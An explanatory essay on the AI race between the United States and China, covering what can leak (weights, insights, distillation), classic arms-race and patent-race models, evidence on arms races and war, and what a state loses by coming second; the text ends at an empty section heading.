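# Arms-race dynamics in AI between states: why falling behind and leaking research are both treated as very costly

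## What the states are competing for, and what can leak

In an AI race between states, each government wants its own country to reach more capable AI before a rival does, whether firms or the state do the work. The main contestants are the United States and China. Both governments spend very large sums, or steer others to spend them, on systems that may not work. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, warned that Beijing's all-in embrace of the technology does not guarantee success, and the same warning could apply to Washington. Governments also treat the leak of a research result to the other side as a national loss. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) set out three principles for all of American AI policy, one of which was to keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing the technology.

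These attitudes are an odd combination, because a government would normally hold back money from a project it doubts will succeed, and a technology that needs power stations and chip factories does not look easy to steal. Why governments hold both depends on what the states are building, which parts of it can cross a border, and how much each government thinks it would lose by finishing second.

### What goes into a frontier model, and what comes out

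A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called the model weights. The weights are random at the start of training. The developer feeds the program text, computer code and images, the program predicts what comes next, and a correction procedure adjusts every weight to make the predictions slightly more accurate. After an enormous number of these steps, the developer runs further rounds of training that reward correct solutions and useful answers. Anyone who copies the final weights can run the model without having trained it.

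Training an AI model requires computing time on specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, data, skilled staff, and algorithmic insights, which are knowledge of how to train or run models better. The process produces the model's weights, a service that customers reach through an app or a programming interface, and whatever research the developer decides to publish. Some of these inputs and outputs spread much more easily than others.

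| Part | What it is | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised processors with very fast memory | Purchase, smuggling, or renting time on them abroad |
| Energy | Power stations and the grid | Only by building its own |
| Data | Text, code, images, records of human work | Hard drives or a network connection |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers | Hiring |
| Algorithmic insights | Knowledge of better methods | A document, a conversation, a person's memory |
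| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training | A copied file |
| Service | Answers from the running model | An ordinary customer account |
| Published research | Papers, code, sometimes weights | A free download |

Chips are the bottleneck for China. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced machines for making them, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of those machines to China since 2019, according to a podcast transcript that the non-profit 80,000 Hours published in late 2026. American rules have also barred sales to China of the fast memory used in AI chips since December 2024. In the United States, officials worry about a shortage of electricity. The White House complained that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. Espionage can't quickly fix either shortage, since a country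 that steals the blueprint for a chip factory, for example, still has to build the factory.

Chips are harder to move between countries than data or trained models, but a company can use them without moving them. 80,000 Hours described a case from 2025 in which four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives. They planned to train the model in Malaysia and fly home with it, leaving the chips there. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but leave those companies free to rent the same chips in a foreign data centre.

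A finished AI model can fit on a pocket-sized portable drive. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

Algorithmic insights take up even less room. An insight may be a way to arrange the network so that it needs less computation, a recipe for mixing training data, or the knowledge that some expensive experiment failed. The best-known demonstration of their value came in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed a training cost of $6 million, at a time when American companies were spending tens of millions. That figure leaves out the research that came before the final training run, but few people doubt that DeepSeek got more out of fewer chips. An insight can also stay useful for longer than a copied set of weights,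 which captures only one model, because it can improve every model that its new owner trains afterwards.

Distillation is a third route, and it requires no break-in. The developer of a weaker model sends a stronger one millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning steps, and trains its own model to imitate them. The resulting model has part of the original's ability, though the original's weights never leave their owner's servers. Anyone who sells access to a model takes this risk. American accusations that Chinese firms distil on a large scale have made the technique a concern for governments.

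A leak is the loss of something that its holder had decided to keep. When a developer chooses to release a model's weights, their spread abroad can be an export success rather than a national loss. Most of the leading Chinese developers release the weights of their best models for anyone to download. The White House also wants leading American open models because it says they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", though it leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

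### Who does the work, and what governments control

Governments train very few of these models. In the United States, private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train most of them, and the White House describes its job as creating conditions for "private-sector-led innovation". In China, technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a few start-ups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, build the models.

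The Chinese state stands closer to its firms, although the difference is one of degree. EUCLERA's English text of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, which governs Chinese policy from 2026 to 2030, gives enterprises "the principal role" in deciding on, paying for and organising innovation. It also provides for a "new whole-of-nation system" to coordinate research, for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and for government purchases of computing services. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) reported that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must use this system to mobilise resources nationwide and achieve self-reliance in AI. Beijing also gives firms direct instructions. When Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, to China in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies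 to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. *China Bulletin* (2026), published by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, noted that Chinese leaders press firms to use domestic hardware but have so far put no comparable pressure on how they train their models.

Washington mostly shapes the conditions in which AI firms operate. It decides which chips and machines may be exported, controls federal land and environmental permits for data centres, can influence the grid, and buys AI systems for its own agencies and armed forces. The White House recommended agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency, and told intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. Stealing trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government is a federal crime, and Washington can classify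 work done under its own contracts. China has its own state secrets law.

None of this means that states run the laboratories, so "the state races" is a simplification. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) openly adopt it in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, leaving out firms' tactics and assuming that countries guide what firms do. The assumption makes the mathematics tractable and does little harm for some questions, since a government that badly wants faster progress has many ways to encourage it. It fits less well where a firm's interests diverge from the state's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is just behind the United States and has also argued for selling China more Nvidia chips, which benefits his company whether or not it benefits the United States.

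### How governments describe the contest

In July 2025, the White House wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that it is "imperative" for the country and its allies to win, as America won the space race. On its web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the government also expresses concern about leaks, saying the country should turn its advantage into a lasting alliance while preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

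Chinese documents have used competitive language for longer. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to build a first-mover advantage, according to the translation in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The council wanted China to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. A few weeks later Vladimir Putin told a meeting of students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he added that a monopoly would be strongly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how, but people who quote him usually leave this out. Russia has not become a leading contestant, and his remark is now mainly of interest as an early,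 quotable statement of the belief that leading in AI brings power.

It is less clear whether Beijing still sees the contest as Washington does. The new five-year plan mentions "pathways towards general AI", but only in a list that also includes AI agents and robots. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concluded that Beijing puts broad use of AI across the economy ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) gave a more combative reading, centred on a pledge of "extraordinary measures". In the plan's chapter on key technologies, however, the similar phrase "unconventional measures" applies to areas such as integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software, which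 are closer to the inputs of AI than to AI itself. Those inputs would be a natural priority for a country under chip controls.

The word "race" covers several contests. A country can trail in building the most capable model and still do well at using AI in its factories. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no single definition of "race", and its editors point to an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

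### Lead, prize gap and security dilemma

A lead is the time, in months, that the state behind would need to match what the state ahead can do today. Analysts usually measure instead how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. 80,000 Hours put China about six months behind on that basis. The two measures agree as long as the follower advances at the pace the leader kept over the same stretch. They differ if the follower loses access to chips or obtains a copy of the leader's weights. With the weights, the follower can close a gap of many months in the time it takes to install a file. Governments may not have even a rough figure of their own. Vivek Chilukuri, commenting on the American plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), wrote that the United States had no standing capacity for such comparisons, because intelligence agencies study foreign AI, the Commerce Department studies domestic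 AI, and the two rarely combine their findings.

The prize gap is the difference between what a state expects from coming first and what it expects from coming second. Abraham and colleagues write A for the first payoff and B for the second. In their model exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and the other benefits only by adopting it afterwards. If p is a state's probability of coming first, and one leaves aside costs and accidents, its expected payoff is

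pA + (1 − p)B = B + p(A − B).

One extra percentage point of p is thus worth a hundredth of A − B, whatever the size of A. Suppose A is 100 and B is 60, so second place is disappointing but comfortable. A percentage point is then worth 0.4. If second place means subjection and B is −100, the same point is worth 2, five times as much, although A has not changed. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but a frightened government may not share that assumption. A leak that lowers p by one point loses the state as much as a one-point research gain would add, so a larger gap between A and B makes both research spending and secrecy more valuable.

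A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so that the other responds in kind. Abraham and colleagues take the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who set it out in 1978, and note that it is most severe when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. AI fits that description well. The White House expects better coding models to serve both cyber offence and cyber defence, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so deeply integrated that they are often functionally identical. A government that does not want to dominate anyone may still decide that it has to keep pace, because it cannot tell from the outside whether a rival's new data centre will serve hospitals or a cyber command.

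## How classic arms-race models work, and what changes when the prize is a discovery

While serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for how two frightened governments drive each other to arm. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations' place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

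Richardson's arms-race model was meant for fleets and armies, which grow year by year and which a rival can count. A race to make a discovery works differently, and economists developed separate models of it to study firms competing for a patent. An AI race between states has features of both kinds of race.

### Fear, fatigue and grievance

Let x be one country's level of arms and y its rival's. Richardson wrote:

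dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each line is how fast that country's arsenal grows. The term ky stands for fear: the more arms the rival has, the faster the country adds its own. The term −ax stands for fatigue, since weapons cost money and each addition makes the next harder to afford. The constant g stands for grievance, the hostility that would exist even if the rival had no weapons (goodwill makes it negative). The letters l, b and h are the rival's equivalents of k, a and g. Later mathematicians have kept this reading. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, for example, treats k and l as mutual fear and a and b as "internal brakes".

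The build-up settles down if the product of the two fatigue coefficients, ab, is greater than the product of the two fear coefficients, kl. Suppose a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. A country facing an unarmed rival would stop at 10, where fatigue cancels grievance. Now suppose k = l = 0.5. With the rival at 10, the country aims for 0.5 × 10 + 10 = 15. The rival responds by aiming for 17.5, the country then aims for 18.75, and so on. Each response is half the size of the change that provoked it, so both sides settle at 20.

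With k = l = 1.2, the same steps run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7. Each response is now larger than the change that provoked it, so the build-up continues without limit. If both pairs of countries start from zero and time is measured in years, the calmer pair reaches 19.9 after a decade and the more frightened pair reaches about 319.

Because the condition multiplies the coefficients, a calm government can make up for a nervous one. With k = 2 and l = 0.4 the product is 0.8, which is below 1, so the race stops, with the nervous side at 150 and the calm side at 70. Grievances aren't part of the condition, so they affect where a stable race stops but can't make it grow without limit. In an unstable race, goodwill can lead to disarmament if both sides start with few enough arms. With k = l = 1.2 and g = h = −10, two countries that both start slightly below 50 disarm completely, while two that start slightly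 above 50 arm without limit. Richardson thought that Europe was near a balance in 1907 and 1908, and that a slightly weaker race might have averted the First World War, though historians are unlikely to accept that.

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. He found exponential growth and took it as support for them. Smith points out that different causes can produce the same curve. Each country's arms industry could have pushed up spending on its own, or both sides could have been responding to a third country. Surveys of later work, including one that Smith co-wrote, found limited evidence that countries follow stable equations like these. India and Pakistan came closest to doing so between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The equations also leave out deliberate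 choice, and Richardson himself said they described what people "would do if they did not stop to think".

### When a rival's defence looks like an attack

Richardson said little about why fear is strong in one rivalry and weak in another. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis traced much of the difference to two features of the weapons.

One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Suppose a rival spends a dollar on forces that could attack. If defence has the advantage, the threatened state can restore its safety for less than a dollar, the rival responds by spending even less, and the exchange dies down as it did when k was 0.5. If offence has the advantage, each response may have to be bigger than the move before it.

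The other feature is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis used the example of nuclear missiles. A missile in a silo on land can retaliate against a city, but it can also destroy the other side's silos in a first strike, so each new one alarms the rival. A missile on a submarine can also retaliate, but is little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines. If both countries relied on submarines, either could build more without giving the other a military reason to respond.

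Combining the two features gives Jervis's four worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tempt states to strike first | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be reasonably safe |
| Offence and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression can pay; an attacker's weapons give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

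No historical case fits the doubly dangerous world exactly. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close, largely because governments misunderstood their own weapons. Trenches and machine guns had given defenders an overwhelming advantage, but Bismarck's quick victories had convinced governments that attacking was the better strategy. If they had understood their weapons, he argued, they would have been in the doubly stable world. A false belief about a technology can therefore cause an arms race even when the technology itself does not require one.

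Jervis also quoted a 1903 British army memorandum that shows this reasoning inside a government. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A railway would give Britain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and both would have spent a good deal of money. Nicholson concluded that building was better on balance. He never mentioned that neither side might build, which would have left both as safe as before without the expense.

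AI belongs in the top row of the table because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. The column is harder to pick because it depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage. A model that finds flaws in software helps an intruder, who may need only one flaw, but it also helps the owner, who can repair them before anyone exploits them. Which side benefits more depends on how quickly owners make repairs, and the answer could be different for drones or biological weapons. A government that has to plan before it knows may assume the worst, that offense has the advantage, as governments did before 1914.

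### Races in quantity and races in quality

A country can gain on its rival by building more of the same weapon or by replacing it with a better one. In *Arms Races* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington thought this choice changed the character of the contest.

The race between the French and German armies from 1871 to 1914 was mostly about quantity. Germany added 25,000 men under an 1880 law that referred to military reforms abroad, and 20,000 more in 1890, after France had reorganised its army. Huntington compared this kind of race to a marathon of unknown length. The side with more resources and determination usually pulls ahead, and a country that falls far behind rarely catches up.

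Samuel Huntington compared a race to build better weapons to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. France began building four ironclad warships in 1858, while the British Admiralty was still building wooden ones. By May 1861, France had 15 ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven. The new ships erased much of Britain's lead by making its large wooden fleet far less valuable. But Britain had the stronger industry, and by 1866 it had 19 ironclads to France's 13.

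The leader in such a race faces an awkward decision about whether to introduce a better weapon, because doing so makes its lead in older weapons less valuable. Britain faced this decision again in 1904, when Admiral John Fisher proposed the Dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with big guns. Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26, and the Dreadnought made all of them less useful. Huntington thought Fisher was right to go ahead because other navies were about to build such ships anyway, and wrote that "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary". German strength in the new class never rose above 64 per cent of Britain's.

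Huntington concluded from cases like these that fast innovation would keep rivals roughly equal, and he thought equality made war less likely. He found "virtually no basis in recent experience" for the constant fear among states in an arms race that the enemy will make a breakthrough and gain decisive superiority. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen weapon only ten months after. Huntington regarded the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as an exception, because the United States had developed the bomb for an earlier war against a different enemy.

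He gave three reasons why rivals stay close. Before the First World War, private arms makers sold to any government that would buy, so the advanced nations shared a pool of knowledge. Later, when governments did the research in secret, scientists working separately on the same problem tended to reach the same answer at about the same time. Turning a design into many working weapons also took years, and in that time knowledge of it was "bound to leak out" and the rival could start its own programme.

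Shared knowledge and parallel discovery both apply to AI, but the production delay applies much less. A developer that has finished training a model can run it on every suitable chip it controls, while a navy with a new design had to wait for the ships to be built. A rival may still catch up, but the leader can use its advantage in the meantime, and Huntington's argument relied on the leader being unable to do so.

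Huntington's account of cost fits AI even less well. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. Huntington took this as typical, with new weapons replacing old ones and the budget barely changing. AI developers have so far improved quality largely by increasing quantity, training on more and more chips. The competition therefore requires sustained, heavy spending, even though the lead can change hands repeatedly.

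### Buying a chance to be first

Economists took up the race for a discovery in the 1970s. In the simplest case, several firms pursue the same invention, the first to succeed gets a patent, and the others get nothing. Glenn Loury (1979) supposed that each firm pays a sum at the outset and receives in exchange a rate of discovery, which is its chance per year of succeeding if nobody has succeeded yet. If one side's rate is u and its rival's is v, then

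chance of being first = u / (u + v)

average wait until someone succeeds = 1 / (u + v)

Suppose the faster side's rate of discovery, u, is 0.2 a year and the slower side's, v, is 0.1. The faster side then wins two times out of three, and the discovery takes three years and four months on average. If the slower side doubles its rate, the odds become even and the average wait drops to two and a half years. The extra effort lowers the rival's chance of winning by 17 percentage points and brings the discovery forward by ten months. Only the earlier discovery benefits anyone else, so competing firms tend to spend more than would be best for society as a whole.

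In Loury's model, each firm invests less when a new competitor joins the race, because it is less likely to earn back what it pays at the start. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) reversed this result by changing one assumption. Their firms pay as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. Each firm then works faster when a competitor joins, because the race may soon be over.

Their version also shows how much of a state's effort comes from the rival. A firm that loses a patent race simply gets nothing, but a state may fare much better or worse than that, so A and B again stand for its payoffs from first and second place. Let c(u) be the yearly cost of a rate u, and r the yearly rate at which the state discounts the future. Its expected payoff is

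(uA + vB − c(u)) / (r + u + v)

and going slightly faster is worth the money as long as

rA + v(A − B) + c(u) > (r + u + v) × c′(u)

where c′(u) is the yearly cost of each extra unit of speed. The left side adds up three benefits. The state gets the prize sooner (rA), it is less likely to see the rival get there first (v(A − B)), and it can stop paying for the race earlier (c(u)). Take A = 100, r = 0.05 and v = 0.1. Getting the prize sooner then contributes 5. Beating the rival contributes 4 if second place is worth 60, but 20 if second place is worth −100. A state in that last position is running mainly because its rival is. If the rival stopped and v fell to zero, the largest reason for haste would disappear.

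In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, a team that has spent ten years on failed experiments is no closer to success than on its first day, so nobody is ever ahead. Christopher Harris and John Vickers fixed this by giving each side a distance still to cover. In their 1985 model, which leaves out luck, a side that is far enough behind gives up at once because it knows it will lose, and the leader can then take its time. Their 1987 model includes luck. The follower keeps going but puts in less effort than the leader, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

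Governments may be slower than firms to quit a race. A company that abandons a patent race can invest in another product, but a state that expects to be subjugated if it comes second has no comparable alternative. It might therefore continue at odds that no company would accept.

The formula u / (u + v) is a simple contest success function, which turns each side's effort into its probability of winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a related function for states that compete over AI or another dangerous technology, and it also allows a weaker side to win by luck.

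### Where AI fits

Computing power is a stock of the kind Richardson modeled. It grows with spending, and a rival can match it chip for chip, but the prize may be something else. Abraham and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence would be a sharp break from existing AI, with payoffs materially different from those of current systems. If so, the patent race is the better model, and chips matter mainly because they raise the rate of discovery. If progress instead comes through a long run of releases, each somewhat better than the last, Huntington's series of dashes fits better. However, Huntington's runners start each dash level, while an AI model that speeds up research on its successor would give the winner of one dash a head start in the next.

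Smith reports a related argument that Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator made in 1999. They proposed that Richardson's approach fails for military technologies with increasing returns, where each unit of effort yields more than the last. The dominant country then becomes more dominant in its chosen technology, and weaker countries have reason to look for a different weapon.

Progress in AI is also harder to see than battleships. Richardson's fear term responds to y, the rival's actual arms, and British officials could track battleship construction in German yards. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the algorithmic insights that determine how much its chips achieve. Each government therefore reacts to its estimate of y, and it can arm against an advance the rival has not made. The patent race has the same weakness, since each side has to guess the other's speed when choosing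 its own.

Building up familiar weapons mainly risks war and wasted money. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race for a new technology adds the risk of an accident while developing or using it. They cite the Soviet biological weapons laboratory that caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Such an accident may be less likely than a war but do far more damage. States also have more control over this risk, because each can choose how much speed to give up for safety. Working faster raises a state's chance of winning but exposes everyone, including its rivals, to more risk, a trade-off that Richardson's equations don't include.

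The civilian value of AI may matter most, because it weakens the restraint that cost puts on arms spending. Warships earn nothing, so each one makes the next harder to afford, but owners can recover part of the cost of AI by renting out a data centre's chips or selling subscriptions to a model. In Richardson's terms, a and b fall. In the earlier stable example, k and l were both 0.5, and a and b were both 1. If commercial income cut a and b to 0.4, ab would be 0.16, less than the 0.25 of kl, and the race would escalate without limit even though neither side had become more afraid. If customers pay less than investors hope, however, fatigue could return quickly, possibly affecting firms before governments.

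Rivals can also trade AI technology with each other because it has civilian value. Richardson later suggested that the x in his model stood for threats minus cooperation, and he measured cooperation by trade. By that measure, selling Nvidia's chips to China would slow the race. But the US restricts those sales because the chips also help China make discoveries faster.

### Do arms races lead to war?

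The two world wars seem to support opposite conclusions about arms races. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, said that the arms race had made war inevitable, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the 1930s then appeared to prove Grey wrong, because the democracies' failure to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan looked like the cause of the next war. Richardson himself noted that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars from 1820 to 1929.

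Michael Wallace (1979) started the modern debate with a statistical test. For each of 99 serious disputes between major powers, he multiplied the two sides' rates of growth in arms spending, so the result was high only when both were arming fast. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came with an arms race and only 3 of the 71 that did not.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Wallace split large wars into pairs of countries and so counted the First World War alone as many separate cases. Paul Diehl (1983) measured arming differently, changed how the linked cases were handled and found no meaningful relationship between arms races and war. Other results fell in between, including two that Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise. Michael Horn (1987) found that brief bursts of rapid arming did not raise the risk of war. Susan Sample (1997) found that most arms races did go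 with a higher risk, except those involving nuclear build-ups and those between bitter rivals.

Researchers disagree partly about how fast spending must grow to count as a race, over how many years, and whether a war among six countries is one event or several. A harder problem is that a territorial dispute can lead two countries both to arm and to fight, even if the arming doesn't cause the war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. They asked for tests that include minor powers, rely less on spending figures and consider several causes at once. Later researchers have increasingly studied arms races as episodes within long rivalries. Most now agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still dispute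 whether the races cause wars.

This record supports only a weak conclusion about AI. The studies measured military budgets, which would leave out most AI spending. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which may make any arms race between them less likely to end in war. But the studies counted wars, so they don't show how often a race for a new technology ends in a serious accident.

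### The quarrel over the name

Some people object to calling this competition an arms race. Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, driven by conflicting purposes or mutual fear. But armed forces fund only a small share of AI. Most of the money comes from private companies, which sell mainly to offices, programmers and the general public. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast that already put private AI investment at $200 billion a year. Smith, drawing on the historian Joseph Maiolo, adds that the word "race" is also misleading, because arms races lack the start and finish line that athletes have.

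Huntington wrote that states have competed over whatever counted as power at the time. In the seventeenth century that was money, and he considered governments' hoarding of wealth equivalent in some respects to a later arms race. In the eighteenth century it was territory, because more land could feed more people and so supply larger armies. If AI is becoming a main source of military and economic power, governments can race for it without buying many weapons. Armies can also use the same AI models later, so the defence budget understates what is at stake.

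This is a good reply to the complaint about budgets, but Huntington's definition is stricter. He did not count the rapid expansion of the American navy in the 1880s and 1890s as part of an arms race, because it was apparently unrelated to what any other power was doing. American and Chinese firms might likewise be spending heavily because they expect customers, and would do so even if the other country had no AI industry. Rising spending in both countries can't show whether either is reacting to the other, and the same problem applied to Richardson.

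Export controls, and Beijing's instruction to its companies to hold off buying Nvidia chips, are better evidence that the states are reacting to each other, since each government adopted them with the other in mind. It is much less clear how much of the private investment is also a reaction, so "AI race between states" is a safer name than "arms race". It describes what governments want without implying that the rivalry explains all the spending.

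## What a state expects to lose by coming second

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." A month matters that much only if the country behind suffers serious harm, so Sacks was making a claim about B, the term in the prize gap for the payoff from second place.

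People who think coming second would be very bad for a state expect the harm to come from the leader's military and cyber power, its money for further research, its use of AI to speed up AI research, or its control of standards and supplies. Each of these expectations depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

### Military and cyber power

The military argument is that a better AI model does more research, the research produces better sensors and weapons, and the country fields them before its rival can counter them. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of finding submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, the field would have made a century's progress by 2040. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and they deter an attack only while they are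 hard to find. Before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that submarine's service life.

A country that fell behind a rival in AI could lose the part of its nuclear force that it most relies on to survive an attack. But this argument depends on AI speeding up both discovery and the work of turning a discovery into a working weapon. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

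Cyber operations avoid much of this delay because they don't need factories. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, built in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to match it within months. In those months the leader can find weaknesses that its rival can't yet find, and it might plant hidden access that survives after the rival catches up. A short lead is therefore worth more in cyber operations than in shipbuilding, provided the rival is slow to find and repair the damage.

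### Money for the next model

A lead may also reinforce itself, because customers buy the best model and its developer can spend the revenue on chips and researchers to build the next one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how supporters of racing extend this reasoning to states. They expect artificial general intelligence to automate most or all labour and accelerate growth, and they expect the resulting economic superiority to lead to military superiority. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, as writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

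American firms have far more money than Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's AI Index, put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

However, a follower can raise money from investors even if it earns little. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. By July 2026 its market value was $65 billion, roughly ten times its value when it listed in January, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The economic route also matters only if the follower is held back by a lack of money, and Chinese developers are probably limited more by chips.

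### AI that speeds up AI research

The most alarming argument is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help with engineering and research, and the resulting AI is better at building its successor. Similar loops could speed up chip design and production. Researchers call a very fast version an intelligence explosion, and some think it could lead to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all fields. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

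When AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage in ability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. By the time the follower reaches that point six months later, the leader has done work that would have taken twelve months at the old pace, so the gap in ability has doubled. But the follower's research now also runs at double speed, so it still needs six months to reach the leader's current position.

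The lead in months grows only if the follower gets a smaller boost than the leader. If the follower's research becomes one and a half times as fast instead of twice as fast, it needs eight months to reach the leader's current position. Half a year later, it needs ten months to reach the position the leader holds by then. China might well get a smaller boost, because AI systems that do research run on chips and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Even a constant lead would matter more, because each month would contain more progress.

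All of this assumes that AI gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they get harder to find. If it doesn't, the feedback loop gradually weakens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a key uncertainty.

The evidence that the loop has started is mixed. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible, because coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. But a strong loop should make test scores rise faster over time, and so far the best-known trend looks steady. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. AI could still be helping if it is making up for new ideas getting harder to find.

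Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. But on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) wrote in the post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that recent updates suggested powerful AI might arrive sooner than people had thought. They linked to a November assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Some acceleration is plausible, but explosive acceleration is still a forecast.

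### Standards and supply

A country whose technology everyone else builds on can set the terms and, in a dispute, cut others off. Developers write their software for a particular chip or model, and moving it elsewhere is expensive, so they come to depend on the supplier. The White House made the point about setting terms when it said that American open models could become global standards. Jensen Huang makes a commercial version of the argument when he argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology.

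China's position shows how relying on a rival's chips can slow a state's AI development. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's total by the end of 2027. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Washington had tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese firms. Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases because it could no longer get enough computing power.

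But this hold comes from chips and the machines that make them, and the United States would keep it even if a Chinese company trained the world's best model tomorrow. The evidence shows that controlling supply helps a country come first in AI, but not that coming first gives it control of supply. Chinese open models are popular abroad, including in America, although they aren't the best. Dependence also pushes customers to find substitutes. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

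### How long the lead is

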